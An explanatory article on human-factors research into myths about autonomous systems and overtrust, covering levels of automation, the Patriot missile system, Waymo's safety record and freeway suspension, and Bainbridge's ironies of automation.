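# Myths about autonomous systems and the problem of overtrust in machine judgement

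## What do human-factors researchers mean by the myths of autonomous systems?

Human factors, or ergonomics, is the study of how people and machines work together. Its researchers study cockpits, control rooms, cars and hospital equipment, and try to fit the machine, task and training to the people who use them. Some of these researchers have listed what they call myths about automated and autonomous machines, meaning beliefs that engineers, commanders and buyers often hold but the researchers consider false. Two examples are that a machine can be fully autonomous and that it simply takes the place of a person.

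Researchers list these myths because they worry about overtrust, which means relying on a machine, or letting it act freely, more than its competence in that situation warrants. A driver who falls asleep in a car whose steering assistance needs supervision overtrusts the car. A missile crew overtrusts its computer if it fires at whatever the computer labels hostile, even though tests have shown that the computer mislabels aircraft.

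Human-factors researchers have long been suspicious of the phrase "human error". *Human Factors*, from the engineers' society IEEE, traces the discipline to military aviation in the Second World War, when investigators realised that many accidents they had blamed on "pilot error" came from badly laid-out cockpits or confusing instruments. *Other Definitions of HF/E* gives the definition adopted by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, which counts people among the elements of a system. On this view, a machine works badly if it works badly with its operators, even if it works well alone.

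### Automation and the two senses of autonomy

Automation is the use of a machine to do something that a person used to do or could do. Dishwashers and the software that lands military drones are both examples. "Autonomous system" commonly means a machine that acts for some time without direct human control, such as a robot vacuum or a drone that flies back to base when it loses its radio link.

The word "autonomous" causes trouble because it has two everyday meanings, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2010) distinguish in *Coactive Design*. Self-sufficiency is how far a machine can do a task without help in a given situation, and self-directedness is how far people allow it to act free of outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that can clean a whole flat, but whose owner only runs it under supervision, has high self-sufficiency and low self-directedness. In Johnson and colleagues'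 account of drones, engineers first had to get the aircraft to hold stable flight and follow a route (self-sufficiency), and then the question became what an operator was willing to let it do alone (self-directedness).

Bradshaw calls the two dimensions "descriptive" and "prescriptive". The descriptive dimension is a fact about a machine and a task, while the prescriptive one is a permission that people grant, and they can grant it on bad grounds.

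### From a Pentagon report to seven myths

In March 2010 the US Under Secretary of Defense responsible for buying weapons asked the Defense Science Board, a committee of independent advisers to the Secretary of Defense, to study autonomy in military systems. The Under Secretary wanted "new opportunities for more aggressive application of autonomy" and a roadmap for pursuing them quickly. The Board's report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), concluded that the armed forces were using autonomy too little, even for functions that already worked: automated take-off and landing, route planning and automatic return to base.

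The false beliefs that the task force complained about were mostly fearful ones. It found that the word "autonomy" made the press and some military leaders think of computers taking uncontrolled action, and that this was holding back adoption. It also advised the Department of Defense to abandon "levels of autonomy", the numbered scales that rank machines from fully manual to fully automatic, and to stop treating autonomy as a "widget", a part that can be bolted onto a vehicle. The task force insisted that no system is fully autonomous, because people supervise every system to some degree.

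A year later Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, took the report as the occasion for a list of their own. The title alludes to the seven deadly sins, because committing one leads to committing others. These are the beliefs they reject:

1. Autonomy is a single thing, and everyone understands what it is.
2. A scale of levels of autonomy gives developers a sound scientific basis for planning future machines.
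3. Autonomy is a component that engineers can add to a machine.
4. The machines that people call autonomous systems really are autonomous.
5. Once a machine reaches full autonomy, it no longer needs to work together with people.
6. As machines gain autonomy, they will simply substitute for human abilities or multiply them.
7. Full autonomy is possible, and it is always desirable.

The Pentagon report and the paper largely represent one school of thought, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. David Woods, a professor at Ohio State University and the paper's fourth author, had been a member of the task force, and the report's bibliography includes two 2011 articles by Johnson, Bradshaw and others.

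The Defense Science Board feared that misconceptions kept useful machines out of service, while Bradshaw and colleagues feared that misconceptions led designers to keep adding autonomy without thinking about the people who would work with it. Both could be right, because someone who imagines autonomy as all or nothing might refuse to use a good autopilot or stop monitoring a bad one.

### Self-sufficiency against self-directedness

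Bradshaw and colleagues explain the first myth with a figure that appeared a year earlier in Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*. Its horizontal axis is self-sufficiency and its vertical axis is self-directedness, and each corner has its own characteristic problem.

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust | Not well understood |
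| **Low self-directedness** | Burden | Under-reliance |

In the bottom left corner, the machine can do little and its operators let it do little, so they do the work themselves, as when someone steers a bomb-disposal robot by hand. Designers want to move up the diagonal from there, giving the machine more freedom as it becomes more competent. Overtrust occurs when the machine has more freedom than its competence warrants, which puts it at the top left, acting on its own in a situation that exceeds its abilities.

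Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, and the paper's example is NASA's early Mars rovers. They could do more on their own than NASA allowed, but a large team of engineers managed them closely because a failure would have been so expensive. Since 2013, NASA has given its rovers more autonomy. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026), the Curiosity rover covered about 6.2 percent of its distance autonomously, while its successor Perseverance had reached about 90 percent by its 1,312th Martian day. In December 2025, Perseverance also made two drives, of 210 and 246 metres, along waypoints that generative AI had chosen. *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that engineers still ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover first and checked more than 500,000 variables.

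The early rovers may not have belonged in the under-reliance corner. Nobody can walk over and right a rover that has tipped over on Mars, so tight control may have been sensible. The figure has no axis for how serious a mistake would be. Bradshaw and colleagues address this in the text, where they ask whether a machine's self-sufficiency is adequate "for the circumstances". Placing a machine on the figure therefore involves a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and two people who agree on everything a machine can do could still disagree about whether its users overtrust it.

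A machine's place on the horizontal axis also depends on the situation. Its competence envelope is the range of conditions in which it performs as its designers intended. In the paper's example, a home thermostat manages a living room very well but was not designed to work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. The military equivalent in 2012 was the drone fleet. The Defense Science Board noted that most American experience with unmanned vehicles came from wars in which the enemy could not challenge US control of the air, and it urged developers to consider jamming and cyber-attack. A commander could infer rather little about a drone's competence under jamming from years of good service over Afghanistan.

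In the remaining corner, at the top right, competence and freedom are both high and in balance, but people may not be able to tell what the machine is doing or what it will do next. Woods calls such machines "strong silent automation".

Johnson and colleagues tried to produce this problem in the laboratory. They had 24 students at Delft University of Technology play a computer game in which a person and a software partner, unable to see each other, fetch coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. The experimenters programmed the partner to make no mistakes, so that overtrust could not explain any failure. Each student played four versions. In the first, the partner needed a command for every small step, such as entering a room. In the last, it did its whole share of the task after a single instruction. The students ranked the last version as the least demanding, but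 also as the one in which they knew least about what their partner was doing. The partner got in their way at doorways most often in that version, which also accounted for five of the ten blocks that went missing during the experiment.

The evidence on overall performance is weak. Average completion times were worse at the highest level of autonomy, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues also report that 83 percent of participants did not get their best time with the most autonomous partner, but with four versions, chance alone would give 75 percent. They deliberately limited the partner to reporting only that it had finished a task. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a silent partner becomes harder to follow as it does more by itself, but it does not show how much of this difficulty would remain if the partner could report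 its plans.

### A shorter list for people who buy weapons

In *Myths of Automation, Part 2*, Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw (2014) applied the argument to Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, whose crews shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. They were irritated enough to suggest dropping the word "automation", because in procurement it had become a euphemism for fewer people and fewer experts.

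That complaint is close to the list of myths that Hoffman, Sarter, Johnson and John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot case, later published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (2018). The three myths are that automation reduces the number of staff a force needs, that its operators need less training, and that it reduces errors. All three affect what a buyer expects to pay and to get. Hoffman and colleagues reply that operators take on the new work of monitoring the machine and coordinating with it, and that they have to be highly trained to do it.

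Calling these beliefs "myths" is the researchers' own judgement, and it is open to question. The 2013 paper doesn't survey how many designers hold the seven beliefs, but it offers some signs that people act on them, such as a US Navy programme that set out to run large ships with smaller crews. The paper uses the word "always" in stating the seventh belief, and few people would defend it in that form.

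The beliefs also differ in what could refute them. Whether autonomy is one thing or two is mostly a question of definition, but counting staff, training hours and accidents before and after a machine arrives could support or refute beliefs about its effects. Part of the 2013 case rests on a forecast that "for the foreseeable future" even the brightest machines would remain limited in the generality of their reasoning. The use of generative AI to pick a route across Mars already casts some doubt on that forecast.

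### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. They usually occur together, but a tired driver may use a lane-keeping system she doesn't much trust, and a missile crew with seconds to act may rely on the computer because they have no time for anything else. The labels on the figure blur this distinction a little, since "over-trust" sounds like a state of mind and "under-reliance" like a practice, but Bradshaw and colleagues use both to describe how freely people let a machine operate. The distinction matters for remedies because teaching a missile crew about the limits of software may change what they believe without giving them more time to act.

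*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes automation bias as over-reliance on an automated system that can persist even when other information contradicts the system. It typically leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. The table lists these terms with some related ones and invented examples.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example | Military example |
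|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated trust | Trust that rises and falls with how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand | A driver believes the satnav on motorways and double-checks it on farm tracks | An operator accepts a drone's position in open skies and double-checks it under jamming |
| Automation bias | The tendency to follow a machine's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence | A driver follows the satnav without reading the road signs | An analyst accepts the label "rocket launcher" without opening the other photographs |
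| Commission error | Acting on a machine's wrong advice | Turning the wrong way into a one-way street | Firing at a friendly aircraft that the computer has labelled a missile |
| Omission error | Failing to act because the machine gave no warning | Not braking because the collision alarm stayed silent | Not taking cover because the radar alarm stayed silent |
| Automation complacency | Monitoring a machine less closely than its failures call for | Reading messages while the car steers | Letting attention drift from the air-defence display on a long watch |
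| Algorithm aversion | Rejecting a machine's advice when following it would give better results | Ignoring a correct warning of a traffic jam | Landing a drone by hand when the software lands it more safely |

### Weapons that act and software that recommends

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It is similar to a mousetrap, which goes off when nobody is there. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends an action, which a person then accepts or rejects. A satnav recommends routes, and military software can recommend buildings to bomb.

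The usual terms describe a person's role by its position relative to the "loop" of control. A human in the loop must approve each action, like a phone owner who must tap "install" before an update or an officer who must authorise each missile launch. A human on the loop watches and can intervene, like a driver using cruise control or a crew supervising a missile battery that fires automatically.

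Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw write that in Patriot's early days the Army decided against using its automatic mode because the system was so lethal. The Army later had to use that mode against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. Crews moved from being in the loop to being on it, where they supervised the system, but the Army did not adjust its training to match.

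Overtrust can occur at different moments with autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. With an autonomous weapon, the decisive moment is when a commander switches it on in a particular place against a particular enemy, and there may be little anyone can correct afterwards. With a decision-support system, a person can overtrust every recommendation. Such software formally has very little self-directedness because a person must approve each recommendation, but if that person approves them all without checking, the software is in practice choosing the targets.

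## Is any machine fully autonomous?

No machine is fully autonomous if the term means doing every task in every situation without help, which no person can do either. Engineers and buyers usually mean something more modest, such as a car that carries passengers across a city with nobody at the wheel, and such cars now exist. Confusion between these two meanings sustains the first four myths. People treat autonomy as one quantity, sort it into levels and buy it as a component, without settling what the "autonomous system" can do, where, and with whose help.

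A machine can be very self-sufficient but not very self-directed, or the reverse, which counts against the idea that autonomy is a single quantity. The belief that autonomy comes in levels is harder to judge, because levels are useful for some purposes.

### Sheridan's ten levels

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers at MIT, published the best-known scale of automation in a 1978 study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. In paraphrase, the scale runs as follows.

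| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
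| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

A phone that asks its owner's permission to install an update is at level 5. If it installs the update overnight unless the owner objects, it is at level 6.

The scale fits a single decision best, and most jobs involve more than one. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a job into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A hospital monitor, for example, may measure a patient's heartbeat and detect an abnormal rhythm without help, while the doctor alone chooses the treatment.

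Parasuraman and colleagues offered this as a method for deciding what to automate and how far. A designer proposes a level for each stage and asks how it would affect the operators' workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and skills. The designer then considers how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be.

### The case against levels

The Defense Science Board mostly objected to how developers had used Sheridan's scale. Sheridan meant it to describe how a person and a machine were sharing work at a given moment. Military developers turned it into a plan in which a vehicle would move up the levels as the technology improved. The board's task force saw the armed services, and even groups within a single service, spend time and money on competing definitions.

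The Board attributed the failure of such plans to the misreading of Sheridan and to the fact that a mission consists of many functions, often running at the same time, each of which people and computers can divide differently. A drone may hold its altitude automatically while one person aims its camera and another approves its route, so it has no single level of autonomy even at one moment. The Board thought that developers who aimed for levels had concentrated on what the computer could do and neglected the displays that let operators confirm it was doing what they wanted. When something unforeseen happened, the services had to compensate by adding people.

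The Board proposed that, instead of using levels of autonomy, designers record who performs each function, at which rank (vehicle operator, team leader or mission commander) and in which phase of the mission. It also proposed that they list the drawbacks of each gain. For example, software that finds the best plan for situations its designers understood well may perform worse in unexpected ones.

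Bradshaw and colleagues added seven objections of varying strength. The complaint that levels give designers too little guidance is fair against the road maps but not against Sheridan, who points out in his book that the original paper was never meant to provide it. The complaint that levels aren't "human-centered" similarly faults a scale for leaving out things, such as usability, that designers could measure separately.

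Their best objection is that the levels don't form a consistent order. On Sheridan's scale, the computer takes over more of the decision between levels 1 and 6. Between levels 7 and 9, it already makes the decision, and the levels differ only in how much it reports afterwards. A machine that acts without reporting is no more capable than one that reports everything, and may just have a worse display. A single number would also hide overtrust, because it can't show when a machine is allowed to do more than it can do well.

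They also object that levels treat different kinds of work, such as reasoning and acting, as equivalent. The 2000 model answers much of this objection by giving each stage its own level, but it doesn't distinguish what a machine can do from what people let it do.

### One air-defence engagement, several levels

A hypothetical missile battery, loosely based on systems such as Patriot, has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the crew must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the battery launches unless the crew stops it. The numbers are rough placements on Sheridan's scale.

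| Step | Semi-automatic mode | Level | Automatic mode | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Radar and computer find and track an object, and the crew sees the track | 7 | The same | 7 |
| Classifying | The computer suggests a label, such as "missile", and an operator confirms or changes it | 4 | The computer applies the label and displays it | 7 |
| Prioritising | The computer shortlists the most urgent threats, and an operator picks one | 3 | The computer sets the order and displays it | 7 |
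| Firing | The computer launches when an operator approves | 5 | The computer launches unless an operator vetoes the shot within seconds | 6 |
| Assessing | The crew judges from the screen and radio reports whether the target is gone | 1 | The computer recommends a verdict of hit or miss, and the crew decides | 4 |

Averaging the levels of the five steps to get one number for the battery is dubious, because the scale puts the levels in order without making the gaps between them equal. The average for semi-automatic mode is 4, which is correct for only one of the five steps, and the average for automatic mode is 6.2, which isn't a level on the scale.

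Comparing the two modes only at the firing step, the one that kills, understates the difference between them. At that step they rate 5 and 6, almost the same. But in semi-automatic mode an operator has confirmed the label and chosen the target before approving the shot, while automatic mode requires neither. If the computer mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile, it makes that error at the classifying step, where the modes are three levels apart.

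A level also doesn't specify how much time people have to intervene. A crew with a minute to veto a launch and a crew with three seconds are both at level 6, although the second crew can do little more than watch. When a dozen objects are in the sky, the battery may be tracking one, classifying another and firing at a third, so several levels apply at once. Definitions of autonomous weapons usually avoid these difficulties by referring to the functions of selecting and attacking targets instead of a level.

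The table is close to what Parasuraman and colleagues would have a designer draw up. Detecting corresponds to acquiring information, classifying to analysing it, prioritising to choosing an action, and firing to carrying it out. Assessing starts the cycle again. The example is therefore an argument against rating a whole system with one number, but not against their version of levels.

### What levels are still good for

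The chief defenders of levels of automation are the engineers Mica Endsley and David Kaber, who published a set of levels together in 1999. In *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies committee summarises the case each made in 2018. Levels give "semi-autonomous" a precise meaning and let researchers study systematically how automation affects people's workload, performance and awareness of the situation. Levels can change from moment to moment, so critics are wrong to call them fixed. Designers also have to decide how much to automate, whether or not they call the answer a level. The committee accepted this case, although its chapter relies heavily on Endsley's research.

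A machine does not have one fixed level of autonomy. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley draws a grid that gives each function, such as guidance or targeting, its own level, and notes that the level for a task can change as needed. A developer who assigns a whole drone to level 6 overlooks both the differences between functions and the changes over time.

A well-known finding, the "lumberjack effect", supports the defenders' claim about research. Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in 2014 and concluded that more automation improves results while everything works, but makes people more dependent on it, so they may do worse when it fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. Testing for this effect requires some way of ranking designs from less to more automated.

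Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the lumberjack effect applies outside the laboratory. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and the expected pattern largely disappears in those four. In the one with air traffic controllers, the degree of automation did not correlate with any of the six measures of performance, workload and awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. The operators were more aware of the situation when there was more automation, which is the opposite of what the laboratory results predict. Five experiments are too few to show that the effect disappears among professionals, but they are enough reason for a designer of missile batteries to be wary of results from students with a few hours' training.

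Jamieson and Skraaning also cite practitioners who tried levels of automation and gave them up. Several airlines began with a rigid hierarchy of cockpit automation, then found that pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, in combinations that don't fit a hierarchy. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes. Kaber acknowledges that experiments on levels have given inconsistent results, but wants to refine the levels rather than abandon them. Jamieson and Skraaning think researchers have had long enough to do so, counting about 65 years from a 1951 list of what people and machines each do better.

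The two camps agree more than their language suggests. Christopher Wickens, who helped develop the 2000 model, defended it against some of Kaber's doubts about its use in design, but he also proposed both simplifying and elaborating it in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). Kaber reviewed the exchange in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (2019) and found that even Endsley wanted a broader model, with the level of automation as one variable among several. Kaber recommends using levels at the start of a project to sketch who might do what, then adding other methods as the design becomes detailed.

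*Designing by Degree*, a naval study, fits this compromise. It showed experts three ways of dividing work between people and an uncrewed boat. Two used the same level throughout, and the third used different levels for different stages of a decision. The experts judged the third the most realistic. So the second myth is false as a belief about planning future machines, which is how Bradshaw and colleagues state it, but levels remain a reasonable way to describe one function at one moment.

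### Can a buyer install autonomy?

The third myth is that autonomy is a component, or "widget". In its report, the Defense Science Board rejected this idea but also recommended that the armed services buy autonomy software separately from vehicles, so that they could upgrade the software without building new vehicles. In making that recommendation, the Board seems to have treated autonomy as a component.

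The fly-ball governor helps to reconcile the two positions. It is a pair of spinning weights that regulates a steam engine, and the Board notes that engineers first applied the word "autonomy" to it. The governor is a component. As the engine speeds up, the weights swing outwards and reduce the steam, and as it slows they sink and let more through. But steady speed depends on the governor, the boiler and the load together. If the load needs more steam than the boiler can supply, the engine slows down however good the governor is.

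An air force can move a navigation program from one drone to another, but whether the second drone can navigate on its own depends on its sensors, the weather, the enemy's jamming and the people supporting it. Bradshaw and colleagues conclude that autonomy describes how a machine, its work and its situation interact. A buyer therefore has to test for autonomy in the place where the machine will work, even though a contract can specify the software.

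### Thermostats and special forces

The fourth myth, that autonomous systems are autonomous, also overlooks this dependence on the situation. Bradshaw and colleagues argue against it with two examples. A thermostat, a very simple machine, can manage a living room alone because its task is so narrow and the conditions are so steady. A US Navy SEAL, a member of the navy's special forces, has far more ability and judgement. People think of SEALs as highly autonomous, but each one depends on teammates for anything one person can't do, and the team depends on other units and on the larger mission.

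The SEAL is more capable than the thermostat, but each is autonomous only at particular tasks, the thermostat at heating a room and the SEAL at certain parts of an operation. Autonomy also depends on conditions. A machine that works superbly within its competence envelope may fail badly outside it, even though the machine has not changed.

Designers can be wrong about what their machine can handle, so an operating envelope defined by their intentions may be larger than the real one. For example, they may intend a car to handle roadworks and then discover that it doesn't. Operators also need a way to notice when conditions fall outside the envelope, and a machine that fails to recognise unfamiliar conditions can't warn them.

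The argument against the fourth myth also has a weakness. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that no system is autonomous because no entity, human or machine, can perform competently in every task and situation. That standard is so high that no evidence about a particular machine could ever meet it, and no adult would count as independent under it either. The argument is a good reason to ask which tasks and situations someone means when they call a machine autonomous, but a buyer can't use it to judge whether a given machine will cope with a given job.

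### Has Waymo made the myth true?

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Its cars are the strongest evidence that the fourth myth is no longer a myth, and for a limited task it no longer is. They carry members of the public through ordinary city traffic and, on the available figures, drive more safely than people.

Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82 percent (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives the distance as 271 million driverless miles. These figures imply roughly 185 injury crashes for Waymo, against about 1,026 for people driving the same distance. Waymo did the analysis itself, and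 Loupia cautions that the result depends on the method.

An independent comparison also found that Waymo had fewer crashes than human drivers. WFTV's *Study finds Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than humans* (2026) attributes it to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. The 68% figure covers reported crashes, while the earlier percentage covers injury crashes, but both differences are large.

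In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. Potter describes the two incidents behind the decision in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the closure incident involved no injuries or collisions.

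Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over the same weakness, and in June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen times its cars had entered closed freeway work zones. It resumed the service later in the year, but the regulator found that the earlier corrections had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones.

The suspension doesn't contradict the safety figures. An average over 271 million miles weights each condition by how often the cars meet it, and they rarely meet a closed freeway lane. The cars could handle closures badly without much effect on the average, especially if nobody was hurt. The average is useful to a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a human driver for a trip across town, but nearly irrelevant to a road worker standing behind the cones.

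The episode also shows that a machine's self-directedness can change while its self-sufficiency stays the same. After people found a gap in the cars' competence envelope, the regulator changed a permit to restrict what the cars were allowed to do on their own, without changing their software. Waymo went further than the order required and stopped freeway rides in every market that had them, five of its 13 operating areas according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Rides on city streets continued, and the company kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

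People also help while the cars are driving. Waymo employs remote staff who respond when a car's software sends a request for guidance in a confusing situation. About 70 of them are on duty at any time, half in the United States and half in the Philippines, according to a company letter described by the technology news site techyes (2026). They cannot steer the cars. In SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says the car "is always in charge of the dynamic driving task", meaning the moment-to-moment work of driving.

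Phil Koopman, who researches the safety of driverless cars, isn't satisfied by this. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he points out that a car can be in charge of the task while a person still performs part of it. The staff make some decisions that a driver would make. They may determine which lane a car should take or propose a path for it, according to Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026). People therefore do a little of the driving if choosing a lane counts as driving, but none if driving means only steering, braking and accelerating.

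In one case, a remote worker's help made things worse. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a U.S. National Transportation Safety Board investigation into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Waymo had told the senator that its software could reject such suggestions, so both the worker and the software contributed to the failure.

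Markey favours stricter regulation and draws harsh conclusions, but the findings rest largely on the companies' own letters. His office asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how self-sufficient the cars are, because a car that needs help every ten miles could have the same crash record as one that needs it every ten thousand.

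## Does automation replace people, save staff and remove human error?

Waymo removed the driver from the car but employed other people to advise the car remotely. The last three of the seven myths concern changes like this one: that full autonomy ends the need to work with people, that machines simply take people's place, and that full autonomy is possible and always desirable. The 2018 list by Hoffman and colleagues puts similar beliefs in terms of a military budget, namely that autonomy means fewer staff, less training and fewer errors.

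Automation often reduces staffing needs and errors, sometimes greatly. The claim about training is much less well supported. Automation also changes the work that people still do, which matters most when the machine fails.

### The substitution myth

The substitution myth is the belief that a designer can hand a task from a person to a machine without changing the rest of the work. Bradshaw and colleagues trace it to an early method called function allocation, in which researchers listed what people and machines each did better and assigned each task accordingly. The method works poorly because people and machines share many tasks. When a machine takes over part of a task, someone has to instruct it, monitor it and handle whatever it leaves undone.

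The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner no longer pushes a vacuum around, but now picks cables off the floor, empties a small bin and frees the robot when it gets stuck under the sofa. This is probably still much less work than before. The substitution myth is the belief that automation leaves the remaining work unchanged, so it can be false even when automation saves a lot of labour.

Bradshaw and colleagues link the fifth myth to research on machines that people could not help in time, such as NASA's Remote Agent software, designed for spacecraft so distant that a command from Earth might arrive too late. Other researchers then pursued complete independence for machines much closer to home, largely because salaries are such a large part of operating costs. Bradshaw and colleagues accept that keeping people out makes sense for some factory jobs, but they note that skilled people had crucial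 roles in nearly all the hardest deployments up to 2013, including military drones, planetary rovers and disaster robots. That argument is weaker now because city driving is also hard, and Waymo's remote staff play a much smaller part in it than a drone's crew plays in a mission.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of what happens to the work that automation leaves to people. It is mainly about industrial plants whose operators watch an automatic control system and take over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one might expect.

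Her argument begins with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which tend to include the hardest ones. Nobody chose these tasks because they suit a person or belong together, and the designer may have given little thought to helping the operator do them.

The operator then loses practice. A skilled operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people best remember what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on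 skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that the next generation of operators would never have learned them.

When an operator has to take over, something is usually wrong with the plant, so the job calls for unusual actions and more skill than average. The operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing, which takes time to learn. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before they took control to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* cites the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447 as signs that operators may be unable to retake control when automated equipment fails.

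Watching more carefully is a poor remedy. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display where little happens. A designer can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. A manager can make the operators keep a log, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the plant uses a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

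Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, whose operators rarely need to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training, which is nearly the opposite of the belief that automation lets a force train its operators less. Her suggestions include a short period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and automatic shutdown where stopping the plant is cheap and safe. She was wary of training operators to follow procedures, since they are there to handle events that the procedures don't cover. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend her idea to their own discipline, whose usual remedies, such as training and procedures, can also make a problem worse.

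### Evidence that skills fade

Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, but there is now some evidence for the loss of skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews studies from medicine and aviation. One study followed doctors who perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After their hospitals introduced AI to help spot adenomas, the detection rate in procedures without the AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' effort could account for some of the drop.

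In a test of 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew an approach by hand than total flying experience was. Other research found that pilots who rely on cockpit automation retain their manual control fairly well but lose more of the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Bainbridge may therefore have been more accurate about the loss of knowledge than about the loss of manual skill.

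Some regulators act as if she was right about both. To keep an active licence, an American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the role every quarter. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. But in 2016 the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the aviation regulator had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient in flying by hand.

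Gan and Gan also give a reason why a sensible organisation might let its staff's skills decline. In their model, people and an automated checker look for the same errors, so as the checker improves, extra human skill prevents fewer errors and becomes less worth paying for. In a worked example with invented numbers, an organisation with an excellent checker catches 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works and 21.5 percent when it first fails. With a weaker checker, the organisation keeps its staff in practice and catches 86.8 percent while the checker works and 75.0 percent when it first fails.

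The managers in this model foresee and accept that staff will lose skills, so the loss isn't always a sign of overtrust, but it is one if the emergency plan still assumes that the staff can take over.

### Four promises from the 2013 paper

Bradshaw and colleagues list eight promised benefits of automation and contrast each with what they believe happens in practice. Four appear below in paraphrase, with invented examples.

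| Promised benefit | Experience, according to the paper | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The machine takes work off people | People get new mental work, often at the wrong time, and have to do more or do it faster | A flight computer saves pilots effort in the cruise, but a late change of runway has them reprogramming it during the descent |
| People can focus on the correct answer | People have more things to keep track of | An air-defence operator has to follow the aircraft, the computer's label for each one and the mode the computer is in |
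| People need to know less | People need new knowledge and skills, and may lack the context for a decision | A driver no longer has to hold the lane, but has to know which road markings the car misreads |
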